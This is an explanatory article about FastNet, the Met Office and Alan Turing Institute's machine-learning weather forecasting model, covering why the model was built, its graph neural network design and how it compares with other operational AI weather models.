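# FastNet, the AI weather model of the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute

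## What is FastNet, and how does it differ from an ordinary weather model?

FastNet is an experimental machine-learning model that forecasts the weather worldwide. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, have been developing it together since 2023. FastNet takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, estimates the state six hours later, and repeats that step until it reaches ten days ahead. An ordinary weather model makes its forecast by solving the equations that govern moving air. FastNet contains no such equations and instead reproduces patterns of atmospheric change that it learned from four decades of past weather.

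The project's web page, the Met Office's *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction*, described FastNet in November 2026 as a testbed, with global and UK versions in development. The stated goal is to learn how machine learning, physics-based models and the judgement of meteorologists can work together, "not to completely replace physics-based weather prediction". The Met Office runs FastNet every day as a research trial, outside its official forecasts.

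### How a physics-based forecast works

Meteorologists call the ordinary method numerical weather prediction. To calculate tomorrow's weather, a computer first needs today's weather everywhere and at every height, which nobody can measure directly. The Met Office's *Observations* reports that tens of millions of observations enter its global model every six hours. Most come from satellites, and the rest from weather stations, balloons, ships, buoys, aircraft and radar. But the observations are spread unevenly, and many are indirect. A satellite instrument, for example, typically measures radiation, which limits what the temperature and humidity of the air below could be.

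To fill the gaps, forecasters start from the model's previous run, which is a few hours old and already contains an estimate of the present state of the whole atmosphere. They call this estimate the background. Data assimilation corrects the background with new observations, and the result, called the analysis, is the best available estimate of the atmosphere at one moment. The Met Office compares the process to a pair of scales, in which the uncertainty of the background and of the observations determines how much weight each carries.

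Suppose the background puts the temperature at a given place at 10 °C, with a typical error of 1 °C, while a thermometer there reads 12 °C, with a typical error of 0.5 °C. If the two errors are independent, the standard statistical method weights each figure by one over the square of its typical error. The thermometer then counts four times as much as the background, and the best estimate is (1 × 10 + 4 × 12) / 5 = 11.6 °C. The real calculation treats the whole atmosphere together, so an observation of one variable can correct another. If a barometer shows a drop in pressure, for example, the system can also adjust the wind, because pressure and wind vary together in known ways. An analysis therefore always contains some forecast, and is mostly forecast where observations are few.

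The Met Office repeats this cycle every six hours for its global model and every hour for its UK model. A supercomputer starts from the analysis and calculates how the air will move, warm, cool and gain or lose moisture over the next few minutes. It then applies the same equations to the result, repeating this step until it reaches the end of the forecast. The computer represents the atmosphere as values on a grid, so it has to approximate anything smaller than a grid box, such as a single small cloud. Meteorologists then interpret the output and adjust the forecast before it goes out.

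Two of the Met Office's physics-based models matter for FastNet. The Global Model covers the whole world with about 344 million grid points, spaced about 10 km apart in the middle latitudes and arranged in 70 levels from the ground to a height of about 80 km. The UKV covers the UK and the Republic of Ireland with points 1.5 km apart, surrounded by a border where the spacing widens to 4 km. The Global Model supplies the weather conditions at the UKV's edges. In early 2025, the Met Office's *Numerical weather prediction models* gave a time step of four minutes for the Global Model and one minute for the UKV. The Met Office upgraded its operational forecasting suite in January 2026 and still labelled the global forecasts as 10 km in that year's data releases.

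### What a machine-learning model does instead

FastNet uses a neural network in place of the equations for the second half of this procedure, stepping forward in time. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training it means giving it an input for which the right answer is known, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting all the numbers slightly to reduce that error. For FastNet, the input might be the world's weather at noon on a day in March 1994, and the right answer would be the world's weather at six that evening.

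This kind of training needs a long, consistent record, and FastNet uses ERA5. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental weather centre, made ERA5 by producing an analysis for each moment of past decades with one fixed version of its own physics-based model. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (Daub, Dunstan and colleagues, 2025) describes two differences between such a record, known as a reanalysis, and the analyses a weather service makes each day. A reanalysis can use observations that arrived too late for the day's forecast. A weather service also keeps improving its model, so its archive of daily analyses mixes changes in the weather with changes in the software, which ERA5's fixed version avoids.

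There have been two releases of the first generation of FastNet. Daub and colleagues describe v1.0, the baseline. Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025), in *FastNet*, describe v1.1, for which they changed the training to make the forecasts more realistic. For v1.1 they used the years 1980 to 2020, with four snapshots a day, or roughly 60,000 states of the atmosphere. Both releases work in the same way at the level that matters here. The network's output is the change over six hours, which the program adds to the state it started from:

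state in six hours = state now + the network's estimate of the change

The program then feeds the new state back in as the next input, a procedure called rollout. Forty rounds make a ten-day forecast. A six-day forecast takes 24 rounds, while the Global Model, which advances the weather four minutes per step, needs 2,160 steps. Each round also handles far fewer grid points than a Global Model step. The Met Office and The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Card for FastNet-global*, published with the trained network of v1.1, recommends a single graphics processor for running it, while the Global Model needs a supercomputer. The drawback of rollout is that from the second round onwards the network works on its own output, so any error in one round becomes part of the next round's input.

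FastNet still depends on physics-based modelling. ECMWF's physics-based model helped to make every state in the training data. FastNet v1 also can't turn raw observations into a starting state. Dunstan and colleagues set the problem of data assimilation aside and assume that an analysis already exists, so FastNet begins each forecast from a state that a physics-based system helped to prepare. Starting from an analysis is a design choice, since ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) reports on an experimental AI system that forecasts directly from observations.

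### Lead time, ensembles and error

The lead time of a forecast is the time between its starting moment and the moment it describes. A forecast that starts from the analysis for midnight on Monday and describes midnight on Thursday has a lead time of 72 hours. Any statement about a weather model's accuracy needs to include a lead time, because errors grow as lead time increases.

Small errors in a forecast's starting state grow because the atmosphere is chaotic. The BBC forecaster Carol Kirkwood writes in *Why weather forecasters (like me) often appear to get it wrong* that an error as small as 0.01 °C in the initial observations can produce a drastically different result. No estimate of the starting state is that accurate. A deterministic forecast runs the model once from the best estimate and gives a single outcome. An ensemble is a set of many forecasts from slightly different starting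 states, all consistent with the observations. If most of them bring a storm across Ireland on Friday, forecasters can be fairly confident of it, but if they disagree, forecasters should give a probability.

The Met Office's ensemble has 18 forecasts, one started from the analysis itself and 17 from slightly altered copies of it. The model also varies a little from one forecast to the next. Because each extra forecast takes supercomputer time, the ensembles run on coarser grids than the deterministic models. In early 2025 the grid spacing was 20 km for the global ensemble and 2.2 km for the UK one. The Met Office's *Parallel Suite 47 (PS47) overview* says that the January 2026 upgrade extended the global ensemble's forecasts from seven days to ten.

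FastNet v1 is deterministic, so it produces a single forecast with no indication of how reliable that forecast is. This is a limitation for forecasters, but it may not last, because the Met Office wants to move its forecasts to ensembles. The Met Office's *On the path to delivering next generation UK weather forecasts* presents the prospect of producing vast numbers of forecasts with little computing power as one of the main attractions of AI.

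Researchers most often score a deterministic forecast by its root-mean-square error, or RMSE. They take the difference between forecast and reference at each point, square it, average the squares and take the square root. If a model forecasts 11, 16 and 8 °C for three towns, and the true temperatures are 10, 14 and 10 °C, the errors are +1, +2 and −2. Their squares are 1, 4 and 4, so the RMSE is √(9/3), or about 1.7 °C. A lower RMSE is better, and a perfect forecast would have an RMSE of zero.

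Squaring gives large errors more weight. Suppose a second forecast for the same towns gives 10, 14 and 15 °C, which is exactly right twice and 5 °C out once. The errors again add up to five degrees, but the RMSE is now √(25/3), or about 2.9 °C. A model that is slightly wrong everywhere can therefore score better than one that is usually right but occasionally far off, which matters for a network trained to keep squared errors small.

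For a global model, a grid covering the Earth replaces the three towns. Daub and colleagues average over all the grid points and over a whole year of forecasts. They weight each point by the area it represents, because lines of longitude get closer together towards the poles. The reference is an analysis (ERA5 in FastNet's case) because most of the points have no thermometer.

### What FastNet v1 takes in and gives out

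FastNet v1 works with 72 weather quantities at every point of its grid. Of these, 65 describe the air above the surface, with temperature, humidity, geopotential, and the westerly and southerly parts of the wind each given at 13 pressure levels from near the ground to a height of roughly 20 km. Geopotential is in effect the height at which the air reaches a given pressure, and meteorologists use it to map the highs and lows aloft. The other seven, at or just above the surface, are two measures of pressure, the temperature of the ground, the temperature and dew point (a measure of moisture) at 2 m, and the two parts of the wind at 10 m.

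FastNet takes in all 72 variables and forecasts them at six-hour intervals up to ten days ahead. It also receives inputs that don't need forecasting, including terrain height, whether each point is land or sea, the time of day and year, and the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere.

FastNet v1 differs most visibly from the Met Office's own models in resolution, the fineness of the grid. ERA5 has points about 31 km apart. Daub and colleagues trained one version of FastNet at that spacing and another at about 104 km. The coarser version gave the best results when they compared forecasts on a grid coarser than either, and it needed a fraction of the computing power. The publicly available trained network is the 104 km version of v1.1. At that spacing, the UK's land area gets about two dozen grid points, compared with more than 100,000 in the UKV.

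| | Global Model | UKV | FastNet v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | World | UK and Ireland | World |
| Method | Physical equations | Physical equations | Neural network trained on ERA5 |
| Grid spacing | About 10 km | 1.5 km (4 km at the edges) | About 104 km (also tried at 31 km) |
| Time step | 4 minutes (2025) | 1 minute (2025) | 6 hours |
| Rainfall | Yes | Yes | No |

The smallest feature a weather model can represent is larger than its grid spacing, because it takes several grid points to represent a shape. Kirkwood quotes the meteorologist Liz Bentley, of Reading University, as saying that the Met Office's UK model can map weather events down to about 3 km across, which is twice its grid spacing. By the same rule of thumb, the coarser FastNet could not show anything much smaller than 200 km. It can place a depression over the Atlantic but not a thunderstorm over Kent. Its six-hour time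 step limits it in a similar way. If a front crosses a county between noon and six, FastNet shows only the conditions before and after the crossing.

FastNet v1 forecasts how much water vapour the air holds, but not rain, snow, cloud or visibility. A rainfall total builds up over a period and is not part of the atmosphere's state at one instant, and Daub and colleagues designed v1 to output only variables that it also takes as input. Dunstan and colleagues see a substantial gap between machine-learning and physics-based models in the range of processes they cover and in their resolution in space and time, and they leave open whether learning from data alone can close it. Later work on FastNet has narrowed part of this gap. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (Chappell, Arana and colleagues, 2026) tests an experimental UK configuration that forecasts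 precipitation, using a 1.5 km grid over the UK and a 31 km grid elsewhere.

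## Why is the Met Office building its own AI model when others exist?

The Met Office began building FastNet after technology companies released AI weather models that rivalled its own forecasts. It wanted its staff to be able to build, test and change such a model. By late 2026 several other weather services were using AI models in their official forecasts, and the Met Office could have adopted one. FastNet version 2 will instead use software that ECMWF shares with national weather services, but the Met Office and the Turing will supply their own training methods and UK data.

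### From a late start to a public model

In 2022 the Met Office drew up a data science framework. It expected AI to change forecasting gradually and planned careful experiments in parts of the forecasting process. Over the following winter several powerful AI weather models appeared, most of them from large technology companies. Kirstine Dale, the Met Office's Chief AI Officer, recounted this in an interview with AI Magazine (2026) and called the models "genuinely competitive" with physics-based ones. An earlier version of the Met Office's project page names Huawei's Pangu-Weather, Google's GraphCast and NVIDIA's FourCastNet. All three were trained on ERA5, a public dataset, so a company could now compete with a national weather service without collecting observations or writing a physics-based model.

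"We realised the race had started and we had ground to make up," Dale told AI Magazine. The new models also raised the question of whether the country still needed supercomputers, for which the Met Office had a £1.2 billion partnership with Microsoft. In 2023 the Met Office combined its work on AI forecasting into a programme called AI for Numerical Weather Prediction, and on 31 October it announced the partnership with the Turing.

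The launch announcement, the Met Office's *AI to take weather forecasting by storm* (2023), set out two phases. Researchers would first build a graph neural network, which passes information along links between points on the globe, and compare its forecasts with physics-based ones. They would then install it on the Met Office's supercomputing system to make the comparison routine. The programme aimed for a seven-day forecast, both global and regional. Axios' *The race is on to bring AI to weather forecasting* (2023) described the partnership as part of an international competition between weather agencies, which used to compete for the most advanced computer model and were now competing to use AI.

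The partners showed a working FastNet at County Hall in London in 2024. They had named it after Fastnet, one of the 31 sea areas of the Shipping Forecast, to honour the Met Office's founder, Robert FitzRoy, who established that forecast. Scott Hosking of the Turing said at the event that the team had matched traditional models in a few months. The Met Office made a narrower claim in its September 2024 progress report, that FastNet matched the Global Model "for some metrics". According to the Met Office's *AI crucial to tackling environmental challenges*, the Turing's chief executive at the time, Jean Innes, wanted forecasters to have within 12 months an AI model they could evaluate alongside current methods.

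The partners met that aim only partly, at best. By September 2025, as Daub and colleagues describe, the Met Office was publishing a daily three-day FastNet forecast of pressure and wind alongside the Global Model's. Both models started from the same analysis. But the Met Office published the forecasts with a delay, as a running check on FastNet's skill, so they came too late to help anyone with the day's weather. The UK version took longer than the partners had suggested. The 2024 report predicted important advances in "the next few months" and named high-resolution UK forecasts as the next step, but the team's paper on a UK configuration came out two years later.

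The team released its papers on v1.0 and v1.1 in September 2025, and the trained v1.1 network became the Met Office and The Alan Turing Institute's first public release of FastNet. The journal *Artificial Intelligence for the Earth Systems* published the v1.1 paper in 2026. The Met Office announced the result that July in *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts*, which described FastNet as "not yet operational". Pack (2026) covered it for the trade press on 10 July in *Met Office and Alan Turing Institute research*. The UK paper followed in October. In November the Met Office said the project had reached "pre-operational evaluation", with work under way to fit FastNet into its forecasting systems.

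### Who pays, and on what computers

The Turing and the Met Office funded FastNet v1.0. Chappell and colleagues credit funding for the UK work to the Turing and a Met Office project called AWAKEN. AWAKEN's money comes through the International Science Partnerships Fund, with support from the Foreign Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Met Office's *International Science Partnerships Fund (ISPF)* describes the fund as a government initiative for research with other countries, including work on climate risks in poorer ones.

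The source of this money suggests that one motive is to help other countries forecast their weather, because a government can share a model more freely if it owns it. In June 2026 the Foreign Office's *UK launches new AI partnership to boost climate security* announced that British experts would share data and models with countries exposed to extreme weather, beginning with better forecasting in the Philippines. The announcement does not name FastNet or AWAKEN, so the connection is an inference.

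The team trained the UK configuration on Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer that the University of Bristol operates. The university's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* dates the machine's full opening to users to August 2025. Training one model took four stages and used at most 64 of the machine's NVIDIA processors at a time. The stages took 540, 720, 800 and 400 processor-hours, or 2,460 in total. At a hypothetical rental price of £3 per processor-hour, the run would cost about £7,400. The research behind it cost far more, since it took many people several years and many other runs. But a weather service can evidently train its own AI model on a smaller computer than physics-based forecasting requires.

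The Turing's position has been less secure. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the institute to put defence and national security first, and in September Innes announced she was stepping down. An environmental project like FastNet might have been an obvious one to cut.

There is no sign that the institute has dropped FastNet. Ten of the October 2026 paper's 18 authors did the work at the Turing, and the institute was still a funder. Hosking's title had become Mission Director for Environmental Forecasting, so forecasting had kept a place in the new structure. In the July announcement he spoke of protecting the public and "strengthening our national resilience", which fits the institute's new priorities. Two of the ten Turing authors give a current address at a company, one at LGND AI and the other at Mistral. Such turnover is normal among AI researchers and doesn't show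 whether the change of strategy slowed the work.

### The reasons the partners give

Speed and cost come up in nearly every statement. Dale told AI Magazine that AI models are "tens of thousands of times faster" than physics-based ones, while the 2024 progress report claimed this only for "some cases". FastNet is faster partly because it uses a longer time step and a coarser grid. The grid in its 104 km version has about 650 times fewer points than the Global Model's. A physics-based model would also need little computing power on such a coarse grid, but its forecasts would be much worse. Neural networks have made it possible to forecast well from so little detail.

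The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reports a smaller saving from daily use. Its AI model, AIGFS, needs about 0.3% of the computing its physics-based counterpart does, or roughly 330 times less. That is still enough to change what a weather service can do. Dale told Tech Monitor that a faster model can also start later, closer to when people need the forecast, and could one day run on a laptop or phone.

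Because AI forecasts take little computing power, the partners expect to run large ensembles that improve the prediction of extreme weather, provided the probabilities are reliable. When an ensemble gives a 90% chance of rain, it should rain nine times in ten. FastNet v1 has yet to deliver this benefit because it is deterministic, and the Met Office could get it sooner from another organisation's model.

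The partners also hope to replace two models with one. The UKV resolves hills, coastlines and individual downpours that the Global Model misses, but running it over the whole of Europe would take too much computing power. A single neural network can take in fine data for one region and coarse data for the rest of the world. Stephen Belcher, the Met Office's Chief Scientist, told the County Hall audience that he would like kilometre-scale climate information for the whole globe, but thought physics-based models were unlikely to provide it for another 10 to 20 years. He left open whether AI could do so with less computing power.

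Building a model also develops expertise, which is a less visible reason but perhaps a better one. In the partnership, Met Office staff taught meteorology and how forecasters judge a model, and the Turing's researchers taught model design and how to scale up training on cloud computers. The Met Office had already worked with Google's DeepMind on short-range rain forecasts from radar, and had used machine learning to imitate the parts of its physics-based models that need the most computing power, but it had not built a complete AI weather model. Dale and Hosking, in *Can AI transform how we forecast the weather?*, listed the problems they expected to face in 2023, including fitting AI forecasts into existing systems and verifying them rigorously. Any AI model would bring those problems, including one built elsewhere.

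Finally, the Met Office wants to decide for itself when an AI forecast is good enough. Dale told Tech Monitor that releasing a model too early would undermine trust that the Met Office has spent 150 years building. In the July announcement she said it would change its operations only when "the weight of scientific evidence is clear". The Met Office doesn't need its own model to apply this standard, because it can test anyone's forecasts against its own observations. But owning the model lets it address the faults that testing reveals. For example, the team knew that FastNet v1.0 blurred fronts and storms, and could change the training for v1.1 to counter this.

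National standing is also a reason. The earlier version of the project page mentions ensuring that the UK "retains its global leadership position" in weather and climate, and in 2023 the Met Office expected more tailored forecasts to help the economy. National standing alone is a weak argument for a separate model, since a country can lead in forecasting while sharing tools with others.

### What others already run

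While the Met Office has been trialling FastNet, other organisations have put AI models into service. ECMWF made its first, AIFS Single, operational in February 2025 and added an ensemble version, AIFS ENS, that July. Germany's weather service, the Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), runs AICON, which Goecke and colleagues described in August 2026 as "an operational global machine learning weather forecasting model". Chappell and colleagues cite AICON as an example of the field's move to finer grids.

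The US and Norwegian weather services both drew on other organisations' work. NOAA trained Google's GraphCast further on its own analyses, and in December 2025 it began running a single forecast, AIGFS, and an ensemble, AIGEFS, operationally. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute (MET Norway) worked with ECMWF on a model whose grid is fine over the Nordic countries and coarse elsewhere. Google released a newer model, WeatherNext 2, in November 2025 and uses it in its weather products.

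| Model | Organisation | Area and grid spacing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single | ECMWF | World, about 30 km at launch | Operational from February 2025 |
| AIFS ENS (ensemble) | ECMWF | World, about 30 km at launch | Operational from July 2025 |
| AICON | DWD | World | Operational, with a paper in August 2026 |
| AIGFS, AIGEFS (ensemble) | NOAA | World, about 28 km | Operational from December 2025 |
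| Stretched-grid model | MET Norway with ECMWF | 2.5 km over the Nordic countries, 31 km elsewhere | First paper 2024, journal publication 2026 |
| WeatherNext 2 (ensemble) | Google | World, about 28 km | In Google's products from November 2025 |
| FastNet v1.1 | Met Office and Turing | World, about 104 km | Research trial |

The Met Office has not fully caught up on this comparison. The public version of FastNet has a much coarser grid than the global models whose spacing is listed in the table, it has no ensemble, and it plays no part in official forecasts. AI Magazine says that FastNet is among the leading models on internal benchmarking charts. Daub and colleagues report more modestly that v1.0 beat the Global Model on most measures but did not match GraphCast. However, the label "operational" does not measure accuracy, and each service sets its own standard for using it.

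### Build, adopt or adapt

The case for adopting an existing model is strong, at least for global forecasts. The UK already helps pay for AIFS as a member of ECMWF. Running such a model is also becoming easier. *Forecast-in-a-Box* (Remete, 2026) describes an ECMWF pilot of a software package that lets public institutions run AI forecasts on their own desktop-like machines. The first generation of FastNet was also not very different from existing models. Daub and colleagues based it mainly on GraphCast, with ideas from AIFS and an earlier model by Ryan Keisler, and trained it on the same ERA5 record. If the Met Office had wanted only a good global AI forecast as early as possible, it would have done better to adopt AIFS in 2025.

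A global model with points 30 km apart is too coarse for some local forecasts, such as which side of a hill will get the rain, and no outside developer has the Met Office's responsibility for warning the British public. The Met Office also holds the archive of UKV analyses, which the October 2026 configuration used for training. DWD and MET Norway also decided for similar reasons to develop their own models.

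A service that relies on a company's model also has to accept the company's decisions about price, access and which weather variables to forecast. If an upgrade makes the model worse at forecasting North Sea gales, for example, the service can complain or go back to the old version, but it may not be able to retrain the new one. ECMWF is a safer supplier because its member states govern it, but its priorities reflect the needs of all its members, not just the UK's.

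Most of these arguments support having control over a model, which doesn't require writing every part of it. NOAA showed that a weather service can take a published model, train it further on its own data and use it operationally. Such a service would need people who understand the training well enough to change it. Building FastNet v1 was one way to get them, though a slow one if forecasts were the only aim. The team gained more than practice, because the training changes in v1.1 address blurring, a fault that many AI weather models share.

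The team is building version 2 of FastNet on Anemoi, an open-source framework that ECMWF develops with national weather services. The Met Office describes itself as one of several national services exploring it. Anemoi provides common software for preparing weather data, building and training a network, and running the forecast, so the FastNet team no longer has to maintain its own and can work on what is particular to the UK.

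The October 2026 UK configuration already divides the work this way. It uses Anemoi's software, a training schedule that follows an approach introduced by MET Norway's group, and UKV analyses from the Met Office. The FastNet team designed the new loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, and wrote its own fast code for the function's central calculation. It then tested the result against British weather stations. FastNet in this form is best thought of as a national configuration of shared technology, and there is now fairly little difference between building a model and adapting one.

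Sharing models and software also has drawbacks. A fault in common software can affect every service that uses it, and models with similar designs and the same ERA5 training data may go wrong on the same days. Agreement between them would then be weaker evidence for a forecast than it seems. The Global Model remains a partial safeguard for the Met Office because it makes its forecasts in a different way. The Met Office also avoids relying on a single AI project by taking part in WeatherGenerator, which aims to build one large model of the Earth system that weather services can adapt to many tasks. If that succeeds, the Met Office will again have to choose between using a shared model and building its own, but its staff will already have experience of building one.

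## How does FastNet turn today's weather into a forecast?

FastNet v1 makes a six-hour forecast in three stages. An encoder transfers the weather data from the grid onto a coarser set of points called the mesh. A processor passes information between the mesh points sixteen times, and a decoder turns the result into a predicted change in each weather variable at each grid point. Adding these changes to the starting state gives the forecast. Most of this design comes from earlier AI weather models. The version now in development keeps the three stages but changes the calculations inside them.

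### The numbers at each grid point

For v1.0, Daub and colleagues list 85 numbers at every grid point:

5 variables × 13 pressure levels + 7 surface variables + 13 fixed or computable inputs = 85

FastNet forecasts the first 72. The other 13 either never change or follow from the calendar and the clock. Four describe the ground: whether it is land or sea, its height, and how rough and how steep the terrain is within the grid box. A fifth is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere. The remaining eight give the time of day, the time of year, the latitude and the longitude, each as a sine and a cosine. Together, the sine and cosine place the hours on a circle, which keeps 23:00 and 01:00 close together, whereas a plain clock reading would put them at opposite ends of the scale.

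The variables also come in very different units. About 5.5 km up, geopotential is around 54,000 in its usual units, while humidity might be 0.001. To put them on a common scale, the program subtracts each variable's long-term average and divides by its standard deviation, separately for each pressure level. If the temperature at some level averages 275 K with a standard deviation of 15 K, 290 K enters the network as +1.

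The reduced Gaussian grid keeps its points roughly evenly spaced by having fewer of them on the shorter circles of latitude near the poles. A grid with a point every quarter of a degree of longitude has 1,440 points on every circle of latitude. These are 28 km apart at the equator and 14 km apart at 60° north, and they all coincide at the pole, so much of the computing goes on the polar regions for no benefit.

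FastNet v1 uses two such grids. O96, with a spacing of about 104 km, has 96 circles of latitude in each hemisphere. The circle nearest the pole has 20 points, and each circle towards the equator has four more than the one before, up to 400. That makes 40,320 points in all. N320, the grid ECMWF uses to produce ERA5, has a spacing of about 31 km and 542,080 points. The equivalent latitude-longitude grid has 1,038,240, nearly twice as many.

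### Points, links and messages

All three parts of FastNet v1 are graph neural networks. A graph here is a set of points with links between some of them. Each point holds a list of numbers, its state, and the network updates the states by message passing. In one round, it first calculates a message for every link and then uses the arriving messages to update each point:

message from v to u = ψ(state of u, state of v, description of the link)

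new state of u = state of u + φ(state of u, sum of messages arriving at u)

The functions ψ and φ are small neural networks whose parameters are learned during training. The description of the link includes its length and direction.

A simple choice of ψ and φ shows how this can imitate physics. Suppose three places in a row have temperatures of 10, 12 and 17 °C. Let each message be a tenth of the sender's temperature minus the receiver's, and let φ return the sum of the messages unchanged. The middle place receives −0.2 from one side and +0.5 from the other, so its temperature rises by 0.3 to 12.3 °C. Repeating this rule spreads heat from warm places to cold ones, much as a simple physics-based model of heat conduction would. FastNet's functions are far more complicated, and nobody chose them by hand.

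Within a round, FastNet applies the same ψ to every link and the same φ to every point. It therefore learns one set of rules for the whole globe instead of separate ones for, say, Ireland and Japan. Local differences enter through the inputs, such as latitude and terrain. Because the rules are shared, the number of adjustable values doesn't depend on the number of points, so the same design works on both O96 and N320.

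### Building the mesh

The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces, placed inside the globe so that its corners touch the surface. The program adds a point at the middle of each edge, moves it out to the surface and joins it to its neighbours, which divides every triangle into four. It then repeats this on the smaller triangles.

After n rounds of this there are 20 × 4ⁿ triangles and 30 × 4ⁿ edges. Euler's formula for such solids, points − edges + faces = 2, then gives the number of points:

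points = 10 × 4ⁿ + 2

This gives the original 12 points when n = 0. The O96 version of FastNet uses n = 5, which gives 10 × 1,024 + 2 = 10,242 points, and the N320 version uses n = 6, which gives 40,962. If the points are spread evenly over the Earth's surface, neighbours are about 240 km apart at n = 5, or a little over 2° of arc, and half that distance apart at n = 6.

The mesh points don't crowd together at the poles. The mesh also reduces computation because it has fewer points than the grid, with about four grid points to each mesh point on O96 and about 13 on N320. The processor's sixteen rounds, which account for most of the computing, run only on the mesh.

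### The encoder: from grid to mesh

The encoder does one round of message passing along links from grid points to mesh points. In the standard design, each grid point is linked to its two nearest mesh points. On the O96 grid, that makes 80,640 links, an average of about eight per mesh point.

Daub and colleagues also tried linking each mesh point to every grid point within a fixed radius, which was 178 km for O96 and 89 km for N320, about 0.8 times the mesh spacing. This makes the number of links per mesh point more even. It made little difference on O96, where the nearest-neighbour method did best. On N320 it reduced the RMSE by about 2% at long lead times and by 5–10% at short ones, when the errors are smaller.

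The team considers this 5–10% effect on the global scores small, but *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes improvements of around 10% over ECMWF's physics-based model as substantial. The choice of links may also matter more locally than a global average shows, because the way the grid and mesh fit together can leave patterns in the forecast, including the honeycomb artefacts that the developers later worked to remove.

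Each mesh point ends up with 768 numbers, called latent features. None of them stands for a particular quantity such as temperature or wind. Training determines what they represent, and the only requirement is that the later stages can use them. The mesh is coarser than the grid but doesn't always hold less data. On the O96 grid, about 3.4 million input numbers become 7.9 million features, while on the N320 grid, 46 million become 31 million.

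### The processor: sixteen rounds on the mesh

The processor passes messages between mesh points for sixteen rounds, each with its own ψ and φ. This stage calculates how the weather in one place will affect the weather elsewhere.

If links joined only immediate neighbours, information could move about 240 km per round on the O96 mesh, or about 3,800 km in sixteen rounds. That is far enough to keep up with the wind, since even a jet stream of 200 km/h carries air only 1,200 km in six hours. But pressure disturbances can travel at around 300 m/s, or about 6,500 km in six hours, so sixteen rounds may be too few for them.

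FastNet solves this by keeping the links from every stage of the mesh's construction. Each subdivision leaves the old points where they were, so the edges of the original icosahedron, about 7,000 km each, can remain as links in the finished mesh, along with the edges from the stages in between. A message can then cross the globe quickly by moving from short links to longer ones, then back to short links near its destination.

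Any mesh point can influence any other in a single six-hour step, because sixteen rounds are enough to carry information between any two points. Each point added in a subdivision links to two points from earlier stages, so on the O96 mesh at most five links lead from any point to one of the original 12. No two of those 12 are more than three links apart, and at most five more links lead down to the destination. The whole route therefore takes at most 13 links on the O96 mesh and 15 on the finer N320 mesh.

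The long links also require little extra computation. At n = 6 the finest mesh level alone has 245,760 links, counting each direction separately, and keeping the links from all levels raises this to 327,660. These counts come from *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), which introduced this kind of mesh. Lam and colleagues also trained a version of their model with the same points but only the short links. It did worse on every variable, except beyond five days at the highest atmospheric level they scored, roughly 20 km up. The long links helped most with geopotential and sea-level pressure in the first five days, and without them GraphCast no longer beat ECMWF's physics-based model on geopotential at those lead times.

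This pattern fits the argument about pressure, although the test shows only that the long links help, not why. The pattern is also good evidence for FastNet's design, because FastNet's processor has the same kind of mesh and the same number of rounds.

### The decoder: back to the grid

The decoder reverses the direction of the links, so each grid point receives messages from its three nearest mesh points. Each message is a list of numbers. The program joins the three lists end to end, which keeps their contributions separate, whereas the processor adds its messages together. A small neural network then converts the joined list into 72 values, one for each forecast variable.

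The program adds these six-hour changes to the starting state on the grid, so the starting state's fine detail doesn't have to be preserved through the coarser mesh. For example, a sharp temperature contrast along a coastline in the starting state remains after the addition unless the forecast change removes it.

### Why forecast the change?

The weather in six hours will be mostly the same as it is now. If the temperature at one location rises from 283 to 286 K, a network that forecasts the new state directly has to predict the full 286 K, while one that forecasts the change only has to predict the 3 K rise. For the second network, even an output of zero would be a reasonable first guess, because it means no change.

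Physics-based models also advance by calculating changes and adding them to the current state. *Advancing Parsimonious Deep Learning Weather Prediction using the HEALPix Mesh* (2023), which describes another AI weather model, makes this comparison. FastNet differs from physics-based models because it moves forward six hours at a time and estimates the change from past examples.

Daub and colleagues cite earlier research that found forecasting the change in the weather more accurate than forecasting the new state directly at a six-hour step. *SciVid* (2025), a benchmark of video models on scientific tasks, compared both methods on weather data and also found lower errors when forecasting the change. But this method left spurious fine-scale patterns, particularly in humidity. Forecasting the state directly removed them but tended to make the result too smooth. Increasing the training from 10,000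 to 40,000 steps helped the direct method much more, so its higher errors may arise partly because it is harder to learn. The test used different networks from FastNet's, but it suggests that forecasting the change can add false detail even when it lowers the overall error.

### Is one starting state enough?

FastNet v1 starts from a single state of the atmosphere. GraphCast and AIFS use two, the present state and the one six hours earlier, which show how the weather has been changing. The FastNet team tried adding earlier states and found that they required more computation without improving the forecasts.

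In principle one state should be enough if it describes the atmosphere completely, because the equations of physics-based models calculate the next state from the present one alone. FastNet's 72 numbers per grid point are not a complete description. They don't include cloud or soil moisture, for instance, or the vertical wind, which GraphCast and AIFS do include. An earlier state could make up for some of this. If the air has been rising and cooling for six hours, the difference between two states might show it.

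Unlike FastNet's developers, other teams found that a second state helped. Lam and colleagues found in early experiments that two states gave better forecasts than one, while a third didn't help enough to justify the extra memory. Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, found that one additional state made their model more stable at long lead times. The models differ in their variables, grids and training, so these results don't directly contradict FastNet's. One state seems to be enough for FastNet v1 as built, but this is worth testing again when the design changes.

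### Forty steps to ten days

Each of the forty steps in a ten-day forecast repeats the whole procedure. The program takes the 72 variables it has just forecast, adds the 13 other inputs and encodes everything onto the mesh again. The terrain inputs stay the same and the program recalculates the sunlight and time of day for the new hour, so errors build up only in the 72 forecast variables. The processor carries out 16 rounds of message passing in each step, or 640 over the whole forecast.

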